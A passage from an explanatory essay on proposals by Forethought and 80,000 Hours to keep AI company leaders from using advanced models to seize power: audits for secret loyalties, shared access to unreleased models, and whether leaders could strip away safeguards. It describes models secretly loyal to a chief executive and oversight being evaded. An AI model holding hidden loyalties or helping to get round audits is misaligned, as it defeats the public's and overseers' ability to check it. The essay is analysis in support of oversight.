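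Audits for secret loyalties have a similar gap. An auditor could confirm that a company had kept every promise in its safety plan without checking whether the model was secretly loyal to the chief executive, because the plan might not cover such loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and its training code. A company could reasonably object that this would expose its most valuable secrets. Several of the leaders who would have to approve this access are among the people the audit is meant to catch.

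Access to the most capable systems is harder to share because there are good reasons to restrict it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. In September 2026, Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, more powerful than the company's best public one, had produced a proof for one of the most famous problems in mathematics. While a company holds back such a model, its leaders and some of its staff have abilities that nobody else can match. Forethought proposes giving several independent bodies access without selling the model to everyone. A legislature's technical office, for example, could use it to check what the company told the government. This would reduce the leader's advantage, but it would also create more places from which the model could be stolen.

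### Whether a leader could remove the safeguards

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. 80,000 Hours also warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove limits that become inconvenient. Even a leader who was not planning a coup might be tempted to remove limits that got in the way when a rival was catching up.

Google and OpenAI have both abandoned limits of this kind before, and neither needed an outsider's consent. DeepMind's founders reportedly accepted Google's offer in 2014 on condition that nobody used their technology for weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis was one of the two executives who explained the change. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence.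 *Fortune* reported the following year that the team responsible had never received that share. OpenAI had already disbanded the team.

OpenAI did need consent to change its legal structure. In December 2024 it proposed a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and later accepted their conditions on safety. A leader who could have discarded an internal policy quickly had to bargain for months over this change, although the attorneys general did not get everything that OpenAI's critics wanted.

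This supports Forethought's main reply to the objection, which is that one person cannot remove every safeguard alone. Forethought's examples of safeguards include government oversight and terms of service that the software itself enforces. The second safeguard constrains a president who rents a company's models more than it constrains the company's own chief executive, who may be able to have the software rewritten.

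Forethought also argues that leaders will find it harder to drop a safeguard if it is a small burden and their colleagues understand it, and that some leaders will never think of seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. This is plausible for someone whose ambition grows by stages, like the fictional Nathan Reeves. But such safeguards offer little protection against a leader who already wants to rule and is willing to wait.

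Timing may matter more than the leader's character. A chief executive who weakened an audit today would have to explain it to engineers he still needs, some of whom might resign or go to the press. Forethought therefore wants the safeguards in place before AI can seriously help a plotter. The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because it needed a new structure to raise tens of billions of dollars. A company whose AI already earned all the money it needed would have less reason to ask for anyone's consent.
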